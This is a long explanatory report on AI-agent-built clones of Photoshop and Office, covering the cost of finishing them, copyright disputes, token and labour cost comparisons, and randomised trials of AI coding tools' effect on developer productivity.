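Reports of individual faults go out of date quickly. Smith downloaded the font update only minutes after its release. PhotoCraft was at version 0.5.0 when ArtCraft put up its download page and at 0.8.2 by 13 October. But the PSD problem remained when Popular AI ran its tests, and it is the hardest one for a professional to work around.

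Professionals need more than working tools. In *So all software is free as in money now?*, Duggan (2026) describes what else mattered in the Chicago design studios where he used to look after the Macs. One studio owner kept strict records of font licences because shipping a campaign with an unlicensed font would have caused serious trouble. Duggan calibrated special monitors so that on-screen colours matched the designers' Pantone cards. The teams were nervous before every update to their main programs and booed any change to a keyboard shortcut. Adobe's file formats had become the default because almost everyone needed at least one of its programs. A designer in such a studio can't switch from Photoshop on her own because she has to send files to colleagues and clients who still use it.

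A hobbyist doesn't have that problem. Smith could see himself making a small magazine with the ArtCraft programs, or opening old Adobe files without paying for a subscription. Illustrators would notice poor brushes at once, while someone who mostly crops and brightens photographs might never open the brush panel. The 45% is an average over all these people, so it doesn't describe any of them very well. People who want a free photo editor can also get a more finished one in Affinity, which Canva gives away. Downes found that LightCraft performed about as well as Affinity, so LightCraft's small size had not made it noticeably faster.

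### The original as specification and check

Thomas got this far in a few weeks largely because Photoshop and Office already existed. Their menus, dialog boxes, manuals and thousands of tutorials served as a specification, showing what each command does, what it is called and where people expect to find it. Someone inventing a new photo editor has to work these things out, test them on users and discard many of them.

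Developers can also check a copy against the original program. Excel's payment function gives $1,610.46 as the monthly payment on a 30-year loan of $300,000 at 5% interest, and a correct copy must give the same answer. A developer can record thousands of these answers from Excel and have an agent correct its code overnight until they all match. Carlini's agents used the GCC compiler in much the same way to find bugs in their own compiler when it compiled the Linux kernel.

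An agent building a new program has nothing to compare its work with. Comparing RasterLab's output with an established editor's would have exposed its faulty noise reduction immediately.

GridCraft's highest score, 98%, is for worksheet functions, probably because each function has documented inputs and an exact answer that an agent can check its work against. Commands are harder to check, and whole jobs are harder still. Nobody can write down a correct answer for how a brush should feel under a moving pen, so an agent can't keep trying until it matches.

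ArtCraft advertises that its *PhotoCraft* can open and save 134 of 135 real PSD files with results identical to the originals, byte for byte. This is compatible with the PSD failures that Popular AI found in testing, because a program can pass this round-trip test by copying the parts of a file it can't interpret straight from input to output. The test shows that opening and saving a file does no damage, but not that the picture looks right on screen or that the file is still valid after someone has changed a layer.

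A stricter check would compare PhotoCraft's picture with Photoshop's pixel by pixel, then make the same edit in both programs and compare again. That would require a licensed copy of Photoshop, someone to automate it, and a decision about how much difference is acceptable, since two programs can smooth the edge of a letter slightly differently without either being wrong.

The same advantage worries people who make original games, because once a game is visible, others can use it as the specification for a copy. One game designer complained to 404 Media that stealing a concept used to take skill and effort, and that AI has devalued both. Lucas Pope, who made *Papers, Please*, said on a podcast in April that he is uncomfortable sharing much publicly about his current project in case someone uses AI to copy it.

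### Why the last part costs the most

Early in a copying project, one prompt can add a menu of commands, since most of them are small, separate and well documented. Later, an agent may spend hours on a shadow that is slightly too dark in one customer's file. It has to find the cause, fix it and check that the fix hasn't broken files that already worked. By then the code is also larger, so the agent has more to read.

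Some of the remaining faults also come from decisions about the program's basic design, such as how it handles large canvases. Each layer of a picture 8,192 pixels square takes 268 megabytes, so a program that saves a full copy for every Undo step, like the simple photo editor described earlier, will soon stall.

The usual remedy is to divide each layer into small tiles, perhaps 256 pixels square. Undo then has to save only the tiles that changed, which is about one megabyte for a dab of paint that overlaps four of them. But every other part of the program has to work with tiles too. A blur, for example, mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so it needs pixels from the surrounding tiles or it leaves visible seams. ArtCraft lists more than 70 filters for PhotoCraft, and a developer who adopts tiles only after writing that many may have to revise and retest them all.

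According to Shokunin Studio, some of the copies shrink filter previews to keep them usable. That hides the delay, but the program still has to apply the filter to the full picture later. Shokunin Studio says Photoshop stays smooth with 100-megapixel files.

The May essay explains this more generally. As Hermes summarises it, gizmo64k divides programming skill into three levels: typing correct code, judging which of several imperfect solutions to release, and choosing the overall structure with its consequences in mind. AI has made the first nearly effortless, and the essay argues that this was never the hard part. The October copies partly refute the essay, which said the category was empty, because five months later it contained a dozen programs. But the essay's account of where the difficulty lies fits the test results well.

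However, agents can also choose tiles if someone asks for a smooth 100-megapixel canvas at the beginning and gives them a test that fails when drawing takes too long. In principle, a copy's developers could check large-canvas performance and undo delays as strictly as the results of Excel's payment function. Human testers would still need to judge brush feel and find out which Photoshop quirks people rely on.

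### What it would cost to finish

According to InfoQ, the project estimated in its October road map that reaching full parity would take another 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours (one agent-hour is one coding agent working for one hour). The estimate appears alongside PhotoCraft's 45% readiness score, so it most likely covers only that program.

No published bill shows what an ArtCraft agent-hour costs. At the Google Docs clone's rate of $21.25 an hour, the remaining work would cost:

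- 2,300 agent-hours × $21.25 ≈ $49,000
- 4,100 agent-hours × $21.25 ≈ $87,000

The calculation assumes that an hour of work on PhotoCraft costs the same as an hour on the clone, although the clone's agent was building something new and PhotoCraft's agents have to find their way around a large existing program. It also uses the prices of older Opus models. At Opus 5.5 prices, the same tokens would cost about half as much, lowering the range to roughly $25,000 to $45,000. The calculation leaves out the time of the people who direct the agents, review their code and test the result.

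It also assumes that the estimate of hours is right, and there are reasons to expect it to be low. Thomas's first forecast for the whole suite was a month. The models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their own token use even on much smaller jobs. The estimate also covers only the hours needed to reach full parity, and if parity means that every command exists, some of the work on readiness would remain.

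Sixteen agents, as many as Carlini used, would get through the hours in six to eleven days if they ran day and night and could divide the job. Missing menu commands are easy to divide among agents, like Carlini's separate failing tests. A slow canvas affects every tool at once, so it is more like the Linux kernel, where his agents got in one another's way.

Shokunin Studio's report estimates that the largest project to build a copy, which it does not name, used more than $50,000 worth of tokens in two weeks, and that any of the projects would have cost at least about $2,000. The largest had 165 developers by 9 October, up from 70 at an earlier count, and they were submitting hundreds of pull requests a day through Claude.

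These are an outsider's estimates, but they are plausible. At $21.25 an hour, $50,000 buys about 2,350 agent-hours, or seven agents working around the clock for two weeks. Divided among 165 developers, it is about $300 each. That could be too low for people submitting hundreds of changes a day, and many of them may have used flat-rate subscriptions, in which case nobody has added up what their usage would have cost at API prices.

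The largest project may well be ArtCraft, which was releasing programs at about that pace. If so, roughly $50,000 bought early versions of at least seven programs, and finishing just one of them could cost a similar amount. The tokens spent on a first version are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a finished program.

### The copyright dispute

ArtCraft's developers call WordCraft a "clean-room" reimplementation of Word, and Thomas used the same term for the Adobe copies. In a traditional clean room, one group studies a program and describes what it does. A second group, who have never seen the program's code, writes a new program from that description. If the original's owner sues, the second group can show that they had no code to copy from. *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite* (Leong, 2026) says that Thomas used AI to reverse-engineer Adobe's programs, meaning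 that he worked out how they operate by examining them. Both descriptions could be true if he examined only how the programs behave.

When an AI model writes a copy of a program, it is harder to show that the work was clean-room, meaning done without access to the original code. A human programmer can swear never to have seen Photoshop's code, but nobody can easily say the same for Claude, which learned from an enormous amount of text that may include code from other image editors. Thomas claims that nothing copyrighted has been copied, according to Creative Bloq. Outsiders can compare ArtCraft's public code with that of open-source editors, but only Adobe and Microsoft can compare it with their own.

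Copying a program's appearance raises a separate legal question. U.S. copyright covers a program's code and artwork, such as its icons, but not its methods of operation. In 1995, a federal appeals court ruled that the software company Borland could copy the entire menu structure of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet because the menus were a method of operation. The Supreme Court split evenly the following year, which left the ruling in place but not binding nationwide. The ruling helps ArtCraft but doesn't settle the matter, and icons or screen artwork that resemble the originals too closely could still cause legal trouble.

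Patents are a greater risk because a clean room is no defence against them. A patent can cover a technique even if the copier invented it independently.

People also disagree about whether the copying is fair. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude* mentions accusations of piracy. Smith compares ArtCraft to Robin Hood and thinks it is worth cheering on because of how Adobe has treated its customers. He hopes that more carefully made open-source programs will borrow its techniques.

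## How much cheaper is this than paying developers?

Two projects in Brazil whose builders recorded their own hours, one by university students and one at a bank, cost roughly a fifth to a tenth as much as the same work without AI agents. Comparisons based on lines of code give savings of 200 times or more, but they leave out much of the cost of a finished program.

### The full sum

The full cost of an AI-built program is

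tokens + (hours of direction and checking × hourly wage) + upkeep

Most bills that builders report cover only tokens. In *ACEM*, El-Ramly (2026) proposes a similar sum for the development stage and adds the cost of the computers that the agents run on. When a person rejects an agent's work, the agent uses more tokens to try again, and the time the person spent finding and explaining the fault also adds to the cost. If people reject 30% of the results and each rejection takes 1.5 further attempts on average, the token bill rises by 45%. El-Ramly has not yet tested the model on real projects.

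If a developer costs an employer $15,000 a month, including overheads, typical Claude Code use adds less than 2% to that, based on Anthropic's figures of $150 to $250 per developer per month, cited by El-Ramly. In a Gartner survey he also cites, about 6% of technology leaders reported spending more than $2,000 per developer per month. At $2,000, the spending is around an eighth of the developer's cost.

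The gap narrows when agents do most of the work. *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how Faulkner, an engineering manager at the internet company Cloudflare, re-created 94% of the functions of Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites. The work took under a week in February 2026, and the tokens cost about $1,100. Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude and then had to correct the agents regularly. At $15,000 a month, a week of his time costs about $3,500, so the tokens account for roughly a quarter of the total. He calls the result experimental, and neither figure includes upkeep.

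In an example from the online calculator *LLM Agentic vs Manual Coding Cost Comparison*, a $4,000 job costs $1,075 with agents, of which $1,000 is for the engineer and $75 is for tokens. The estimate is far more sensitive to the engineer's hours, since doubling them would nearly double the total, while doubling the token bill would raise it by 7%.

### What a team would have charged

The usual way to show a large saving is to estimate the replacement cost, meaning what a team of developers would have charged to write the same program. People often use COCOMO, a formula that the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. Its basic version is

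person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

Because the exponent is slightly above 1, large programs cost a little more per line than small ones. For 100,000 lines, the formula gives 2.4 × 125.9, or about 302 person-months, where a person-month is one person's work for one month. At $15,000 per person-month, that comes to about $4.5 million.

Carlini's compiler has 100,000 lines and cost just under $20,000 in tokens, so by this method it was about 225 times cheaper than paying a team. That figure has several problems.

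AI-written code tends to be longer than necessary, which inflates savings estimates based on line count. Carlini found that his agents often rewrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the program, and he gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates. If a careful team could have written the same program in 50,000 lines, the formula gives 146 person-months and the replacement cost drops to $2.2 million.

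The compiler is also unfinished, whereas COCOMO estimates the work to deliver a complete product. Carlini's agents had only begun to write an assembler and a linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that runs. Both were still faulty, so he used GCC's versions for his demonstration. Finishing the compiler might cost a lot more, as the ArtCraft estimates suggest for Photoshop.

If Carlini worked on the compiler full time for two weeks, his own time adds about $7,000 to the bill, an increase of about a third.

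The formula is a weak basis for the comparison. Boehm fitted it to 63 projects at the aerospace company TRW, the largest about 100,000 lines and some of them in assembly code. Today's languages and free libraries do far more per line. The 302 person-months also come from the easiest of Boehm's three settings, meant for small teams on familiar work. The hardest setting gives 904 person-months for the same 100,000 lines, or $13.6 million. A more detailed version of the formula multiplies the effort by 0.70 for very capable programmers and by 1.42 for weak ones. Boehm's group published a new version based on 161 projects in 2000, but El-Ramly points out that it has no term for work done by agents.

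*Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (Neves, Gama and Garcia, 2026) is a rare check on these costs because it reports both money and hours. Six students at the Federal University of Pernambuco spent an academic term building an assistant of about 21,000 lines, excluding tests, that helps programmers navigate unfamiliar code. The tools cost $69, and the students logged 35.2 hours. At a local mid-level wage of $6.67 an hour, their time was worth $235, for a total of $304.

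The team estimated, task by task, that professionals would have needed 329 hours without AI, worth $3,005, which makes the AI-assisted project 9.9 times cheaper. Their first analysis had put the figure at 19.4 times. It used wages from Brazil's largest cities, which are about 85% higher than local ones, and multiplied token counts by API prices even though the coding agent ran on a flat subscription.

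For 21,000 lines of code, COCOMO gives about 59 person-months, or nearly 9,000 hours, which is 27 times the students' own estimate. At the average wage behind that estimate, about $9 an hour, the project would be about 270 times cheaper than paying developers, rather than ten times.

The 9.9 ratio is uncertain too. The 329 hours are the students' guess, made afterwards, at how long work that nobody did would have taken. The 35.2 hours look low for six people who delivered more than 25 features, at under six hours each for the whole term. If they worked twice as long, the ratio would fall to 5.6.

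### Why ten times faster coding is not ten times faster work

Writing code is only part of building a program. If it takes 30 hours of a 100-hour project and an agent makes it ten times faster, those 30 hours become 3. The other 70 hours stay the same, so the project takes 73 hours and is 1.37 times faster overall. The general formula is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

where s is the share of the work that gets faster and k is how many times faster it gets. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would still need 70 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − s), or 1.43 here. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents.

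In three recent papers, writing code took up less than a third of developers' working week. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in the summer of 2024. They spent about 11% of their week coding new features, 12% on meetings and communication, 9% on debugging and 5% on reviewing other people's code. Only 8% of the developers invited took part, and the survey ran during a security drive at Microsoft, which may have made the week unusual. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites industry surveys by IDC and Atlassian that both put coding at 16%. In a smaller field study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers spent 29% of their week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests.

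The figures differ partly because researchers divide developers' weeks into different activities. Kumar and colleagues listed sixteen, so they counted writing tests and tidying up old code separately from coding.

| Work that gets faster | Share of the week | Speed-up if it becomes ten times faster | Speed-up if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding new features, from Kumar and colleagues | 11% | 1.11 | 1.12 |
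| Coding, from the surveys in *Knowledge Activation* | 16% | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Writing code, from the study of 21 developers | 29% | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Writing code, debugging and running tests, from the same study | 53% | 1.91 | 2.13 |

The bottom row is probably the fairest for a current coding agent, which can also run tests and fix the failures. Even then, developers would need a little over half the time they would need without it, far more than a tenth.

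A hobbyist with no meetings, colleagues or release schedule might spend 80% of their hours writing and debugging code. If AI tools make that work ten times faster, the whole project goes 3.6 times faster. This may partly explain why people working alone report much larger gains than companies do.

The formula applies to a fixed project that a team wants to finish sooner. A team can also use the time it saves to build things it otherwise wouldn't have built, and the gains from that have no similar limit.

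### Whether agents now shorten the other stages

The best recent evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026, using public activity and Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that few of the comparison group would already be using it.

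Developers who had adopted code completion, then agents that work alongside them, and finally agents that work unattended made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. With the agents that work alongside them, developers produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. That makes them more than eight times as productive when measured by lines of code, as in COCOMO, but only 1.2 times as productive when measured by releases.

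Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages where people still review, combine and release the code. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. The study is limited because it relies mainly on public projects, which provide little evidence about software that companies write for their own use, and because the developers chose when to adopt the tools.

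Microsoft engineers describe the same problem in *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (Pavlenko, Crivat et al., 2026), writing that even a tenfold improvement in coding brings only modest gains across the whole development process. They therefore use agents for the other stages too. One agent looks for the parts of a system most worth improving, while others try out changes, review them and investigate failures after release. The engineers report three times the engineering efficiency of ordinary coding agents across tens of Microsoft projects.

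However, they limited the system to tasks where a computer can measure success, such as making a database answer queries faster. They call review an increasingly costly bottleneck as the amount of AI-written code grows, and their evidence of shorter review waits is still anecdotal. The students in Pernambuco saw a similar pattern, estimating that AI did about 95% of the code writing and 80% of the debugging, but only 20% of the work on architectural decisions.

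### One engineer in place of four

A team can also save time by having fewer people to coordinate. Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues (2026) studied this at Itaú Unibanco, one of Latin America's largest banks, in *One Developer Is All You Need*. The bank needed a service that lets people without an account sign documents electronically, and had planned to assign four engineers to it for six three-week sprints. Instead, one engineer with more than eight years of experience, four of them with the bank's systems, did the job with AI agents in August and September 2025.

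The engineer first used one agent to turn the product's requirements into small tasks and another to write a detailed specification for each. He then closely supervised an agent on the business rules and the parts customers see, and let another work alone on routine connections and infrastructure. Automatic checks blocked any code that failed a test or fell short on test coverage, and people approved each feature before release.

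| | Plan for four engineers | One engineer with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 sprints, about 18 weeks | 3 sprints, about 9 weeks |
| Staffing cost | R$492,000 | R$60,000 |
| AI tools | Not given | R$5,000 to R$7,000 |

He delivered all five planned features and accepted 90% of the AI's code without structural changes at first review. Testers found one fault before release, and no others had appeared by the time of the study. The project cost about 7.5 times less than planned, including the cost of the tools.

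Comparing against the plan may overstate the savings, though. The same team had previously delivered four to five features in four sprints. At that pace, it would have finished these five in four or five sprints instead of six, at a cost of R$328,000 to R$410,000, which makes the one-engineer version five to six times cheaper. The R$60,000 also implies about the same weekly rate per person as the plan, so it probably leaves out the accessibility specialist and the others who checked the work.

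Vilas Boas and colleagues report that the hours needed per unit of complexity fell by 51%, but their own figures, 8.93 and 2.2 hours, give a fall of 75%. The later sprints also included more work on screens and menus, which the bank's scoring system rates as more complex than equivalent work behind the scenes.

The work took nine person-weeks instead of the planned 72, and Vilas Boas and colleagues credit much of the saving to the disappearance of handoffs. Faster coding can't explain a drop that large. Questions that used to wait days for a meeting between an analyst, an architect and a tester now took the engineer a few minutes with an agent. He got through more pieces of work, but each still took 15 to 20 days to reach customers because it had to wait for approvals and scheduled release checks.

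This evidence comes from one project, and its engineer was one of the researchers. They think few engineers have the necessary breadth, and they warn that the project would have stalled if he had fallen ill or left. They suggest that two engineers and a part-time product specialist would be safer, though they haven't tested this. Two engineers for the same nine weeks, with twice the tools, would still cost about 27% of the original plan, not counting the specialist's pay.

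### Build or buy

If software becomes this much cheaper to make, people might stop renting it. In January 2025, the software researcher Geoffrey Litt argued that if code became 100 times cheaper, people would often build software they now buy, and everyone could own their tools (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Whether building a program is cheaper than buying one depends a lot on who uses it. Photoshop alone costs an individual $22.99 a month, according to Capterra's *Adobe Photoshop Pricing 2026*, but PetaPixel's *How Much is Photoshop in 2026?* lists a photographers' plan with both Photoshop and Lightroom for $19.99. Suppose a photographer pays for that plan but only crops pictures, corrects their colours and adds a watermark. She builds a small program for those three jobs with one month of a $20 AI subscription and five hours of her time, which she values at $30 an hour, for a total of $170.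 If she cancels the plan and spends an hour every three months on repairs, which adds $10 a month, she saves $9.99 a month and breaks even after about 17 months.

Small changes in her hours make a big difference:

- If she doesn't count her time because she enjoys the work, the program pays for itself in about a month.
- If it takes her 15 hours, she needs almost four years.
- If repairs take 40 minutes a month, she never breaks even.
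- If she keeps the AI subscription going just for repairs, she pays a cent more each month than she did for Photoshop and Lightroom.

A fuller copy is harder to justify for one person. At $19.99 a month, it would take more than eight years to recover the $2,000 that Photon Studio first cost, without counting anyone's time. Building makes more sense for someone who pays for the whole Adobe suite but needs only a few functions from three programs. The suite cost $69.99 a month in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *When should you upgrade to Adobe Creative Cloud Pro?* (2025). Three small tools like the photographer's would cost $470 to build and $30 a month to repair, so the subscriber would break even in about a year. Building may be unnecessary if a free program such as Affinity has the functions the subscriber needs.

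With thousands of users, the token bill hardly matters. Suppose an association of 3,000 professional photographers wants to replace its members' $19.99-a-month plans, which cost about $720,000 a year in total. It spends $100,000 on tokens to build a copy, or $20,000 a year spread over five years. Two developers and a support person, at $15,000 a month each, cost another $540,000 a year. Faults in the copy cost each member two hours of work a year, which at $50 an hour adds up to $300,000.

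| | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Tokens, spread over five years | $20,000 |
| Three staff | $540,000 |
| Members' lost time | $300,000 |
| Total | $860,000 |

The association loses $140,000 a year on the copy, and would still lose $120,000 if the tokens were free. With only two staff, it would save about $40,000, but it would lose money if each member lost a third hour. More members would spread the cost of the staff. But if each member lost five hours a year, worth $250, the copy would cost more than the $240 subscription however many members there were.

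*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a computer simulation of teams of developers and agents. Herbold searched for the cheapest team in 432 scenarios, varying the developers' skill, the agents' ability and price, and the cost of a bug, among other factors. Bugs that reached users were the largest cost, and the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. At realistic speeds of development, those teams still spent more on developers than on agents. Teams with capable agents were usually cheaper than teams without any, but weak agents brought no consistent saving. These results depend on Herbold's assumptions, especially the cost of a bug, which varies widely between users: a bug that is a nuisance to the photographer, who can fix or ignore it, can interrupt 3,000 people's work on the same morning at the association.

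## What did the first randomised trials find?

In the first randomised trials, developers using AI wrote a small program in less than half the time. With AI, engineers at Google finished a more realistic task in about a fifth less time, and developers at three large companies completed about a quarter more pull requests. Unlike the two Brazilian projects, these trials had a comparison group.

The first randomised trials ran between 2022 and 2024 and tested code completion and similar tools. Their results are therefore dated and provide little evidence about what an agent running overnight can do.

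### A toy web server

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 professional programmers through the freelancing website Upwork in May and June 2022. Most were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan, and they had six years of coding experience on average. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to use GitHub Copilot, after a one-minute video about it, and 50 to work without it. Both groups could search the web as usual.

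All participants wrote the same JavaScript program, a toy web server. It had to read a request supplied as text and return the right reply, such as the contents of a file or a "not found" error, but it didn't have to handle real network traffic. Participants could see twelve automatic tests and were timed until their code passed all of them. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

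Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). This means Copilot users worked 2.3 times as fast, though people often describe the result as "55.8% faster". The four slowest participants, who each took over five hours, were all in the group without Copilot, but the result held when the researchers left them out. Participants guessed that Copilot saved much less time, about 35%.

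The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the finishers are comparable, because different kinds of people may have given up in each group. The finishing rates were fairly close, at 78% with Copilot and 70% without, so this probably didn't change the result much.

The choice of task matters more, because simple web servers are a common programming exercise and Copilot was trained on a huge amount of public code. The pay scheme also rewarded speed, and nobody assessed the quality of the code beyond the twelve tests. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

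### A more realistic task at Google

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, looked for a task closer to ordinary work at Google than the web server task. In June and July 2024 they recruited 96 full-time engineers who had been at the company for at least a year and knew C++. All of them learned to use three AI features: one that completed code as they typed, one that adjusted pasted code to fit its new surroundings, and one that turned a written request into code. The researchers then randomly assigned 48 engineers to work with the features on and 48 to work with them off.

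The engineers received ten files of unfamiliar code, 474 lines in all, and were asked to add a service that recorded messages from a fictional product. They had to navigate the code, edit several files, and update the build settings and tests until everything passed.

Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without took 114, so the AI group took 16% less time. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, such as seniority and daily coding hours, the estimated reduction was 21%. The 95% interval runs from about 40% less time to 3% more, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI made no difference.

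The interval is wide because individual times ranged from 4 to 271 minutes, and with only 48 people in each group, a few very fast or slow engineers can shift the average a lot. Engineers who normally coded for five or more hours a day took 32% less time than the rest, whether or not they had AI. That difference is larger than the one the researchers attributed to the AI.

The researchers all worked at Google and were testing its tools, which outsiders couldn't use. They acknowledged the risk of bias. Their trial is still a better guide to professional work than the toy web server trial, because the engineers had to understand existing code before they could change it.

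### Three companies and 4,867 developers

Both of those trials lasted a few hours. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed trials in which three companies offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers in their normal jobs. The companies were Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture, and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

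| Company | Developers analysed | How access differed | More pull requests among Copilot users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | Random half offered Copilot, September 2022 to April 2023 | 27.4% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 316 | Random 61% offered Copilot, July to December 2023 | 17.9% | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | Teams given access in random order over six weeks, autumn 2023 | 54.0% | −30% to 138% |
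| Combined | 4,867 | | 26.1% | 6% to 46% |

Only Accenture's estimate is below the combined figure, but all three are imprecise, and at Accenture and the manufacturer the interval includes zero.

Gains in output are hard to detect partly because most developers complete no pull requests in a typical week. At Accenture, developers averaged one every eight weeks, because each change goes into a client's live system and has to pass several rounds of review. A few developers having a good month can easily hide a 20% gain.

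Another reason is that many developers did not take up the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%, but in April the company opened Copilot to everyone because people in the comparison group were asking for it. At the manufacturer, the first teams got access only about six weeks before the last.

Low uptake also makes the effect on users harder to estimate. The researchers randomised who was offered Copilot, not who used it, so they first measured the effect of the offer and then scaled it up to estimate the effect of use. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers who had the offer completed 3.9% more pull requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer raised use of Copilot by an average of 17.6 percentage points over that period. If it affected output only through that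 extra use, the effect on users is 3.9 / 0.176, or about 22%. The same division raises the margin of error from 7.5 to 43 percentage points.

To get a more precise estimate, Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot. This is reasonable, but the result depends on it. Without the weighting, the combined estimate is 18.7%, with an interval from −11% to 48%. One of the researchers entered the trials in a public registry only after they had ended (Peng 2024, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*), so readers can't tell from the registry whether the team chose this analysis before seeing the data.

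The combined figure also mostly reflects the Microsoft trial. The average gives more weight to more precise estimates, so Microsoft's result makes up about 64% of it, Accenture's 30% and the manufacturer's 6%, although the manufacturer had the most developers.

The 26% figure excludes an earlier trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned in 2023 after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, those with Copilot completed an estimated 39% fewer pull requests, with a margin of error of 72 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

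Cui and colleagues suggest some reasons why Accenture's gain might really be smaller than Microsoft's. Accenture's developers probably use a wider range of programming languages, including some that Copilot handled less well. Managers there also encouraged people to sign up, so some may have done so to please them rather than because they expected Copilot to help. But the interval is so wide that the gap between the two companies may be due to chance.

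The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved Copilot users' pull requests about 10% more often. At Accenture, developers using Copilot compiled their code almost twice as often, and the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%. These developers may have been accepting suggestions and compiling to see whether the code worked.

The companies ran the trials themselves to decide whether to adopt Copilot. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, and an MIT initiative on generative AI funded two others.

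### Less experienced developers gained more

At Microsoft, recent hires increased their output by 27% to 39% with Copilot, depending on the measure, and longer-serving developers by 8% to 13%. Junior staff gained 21% to 40% and senior staff 7% to 16%. Recent hires were also more likely to try Copilot (82% against 72%) and to keep using it. The newer and more junior groups gained more on all three main measures of output, but none of the differences between the groups was large enough to rule out chance. Time at Microsoft is also only a rough guide to experience, since a developer who joined after 15 years elsewhere would count as a recent hire.

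Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern among the freelancers. Copilot saved them about eight minutes less for each additional year of experience, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

In the Google trial, by contrast, senior engineers seemed to gain more, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. Paradis and colleagues suggest that AI couldn't yet make up for a lack of skill on a complex task, since someone still had to check and correct its code. Their sample also included no real beginners.

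Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding tools in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found similar results. Junior developers appear to benefit more, while studies of senior developers found smaller gains, no gains or, in some cases, a loss.

A larger gain for juniors makes sense for code-completion tools, because the suggestions supply what a beginner would otherwise have to look up. Beginners may not gain more when building a whole program, where someone has to notice problems such as the undo history filling up the memory. None of these trials included people who can't program at all, some of whom now make their own apps with agents.

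### From a short task to a whole program

In these trials, someone else had usually decided what to build before the measured work began, and measurement stopped when the tests passed or a colleague accepted the code. For the photo editor described earlier, the measured work would include writing a feature such as Undo and some of the testing, but little of the other work.

Developers spend only 11% to 29% of their week writing code, according to the working-time studies discussed earlier, which helps explain the gap between the freelancers' 55.8% and the companies' 26%. If Copilot made all their coding 2.3 times as fast, they would get only 7% to 19% more done in a week. The companies' 26% is a little higher, but its confidence interval covers that whole range.

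A 26% rise in pull requests doesn't necessarily mean 26% more finished software, because developers could split the same work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues, however, think the typical size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company. In the GitHub study described earlier, Demirer and colleagues found that code completion raised commits by 36% but releases by only 10%.

None of the trials measured the cost of maintaining the code either. If a developer saved an hour by accepting a suggestion she only half understood, and a colleague spent three hours the following year finding the fault in it, the trial would count only the hour saved. Most other research has the same gap. Of the 27 studies in Wittig and colleagues' review that set out to measure productivity, 17 observed developers only once and six followed them over a long period. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for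 AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 surveys of people who use these tools and found that most looked at immediate productivity rather than long-term maintenance.

Tests of newer tools have produced much more varied results. In some, developers wrote much more code with agents, but in a trial by the research group METR (2026), experienced developers took 19% longer with AI.

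## Why were experienced developers slower with AI in 2025, and does that still hold?

In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, probably because they knew their projects very well and the AI tools of the time made many mistakes in large programs. AI almost certainly no longer slows down developers who use current agents. It is still unclear how much faster it makes them, partly because many now refuse to work without it.

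### The trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average. The typical developer had more than a decade of experience and had worked on their project for about five years. The freelancers and Google engineers in the earlier trials worked on code they had never seen.

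The trial ran from February to June 2025 and followed these steps:

1. Each developer listed real jobs that their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split anything that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided, separately for each task, whether the developer could use AI.
4. When the coin allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When the coin ruled it out, they could still use ordinary search engines.
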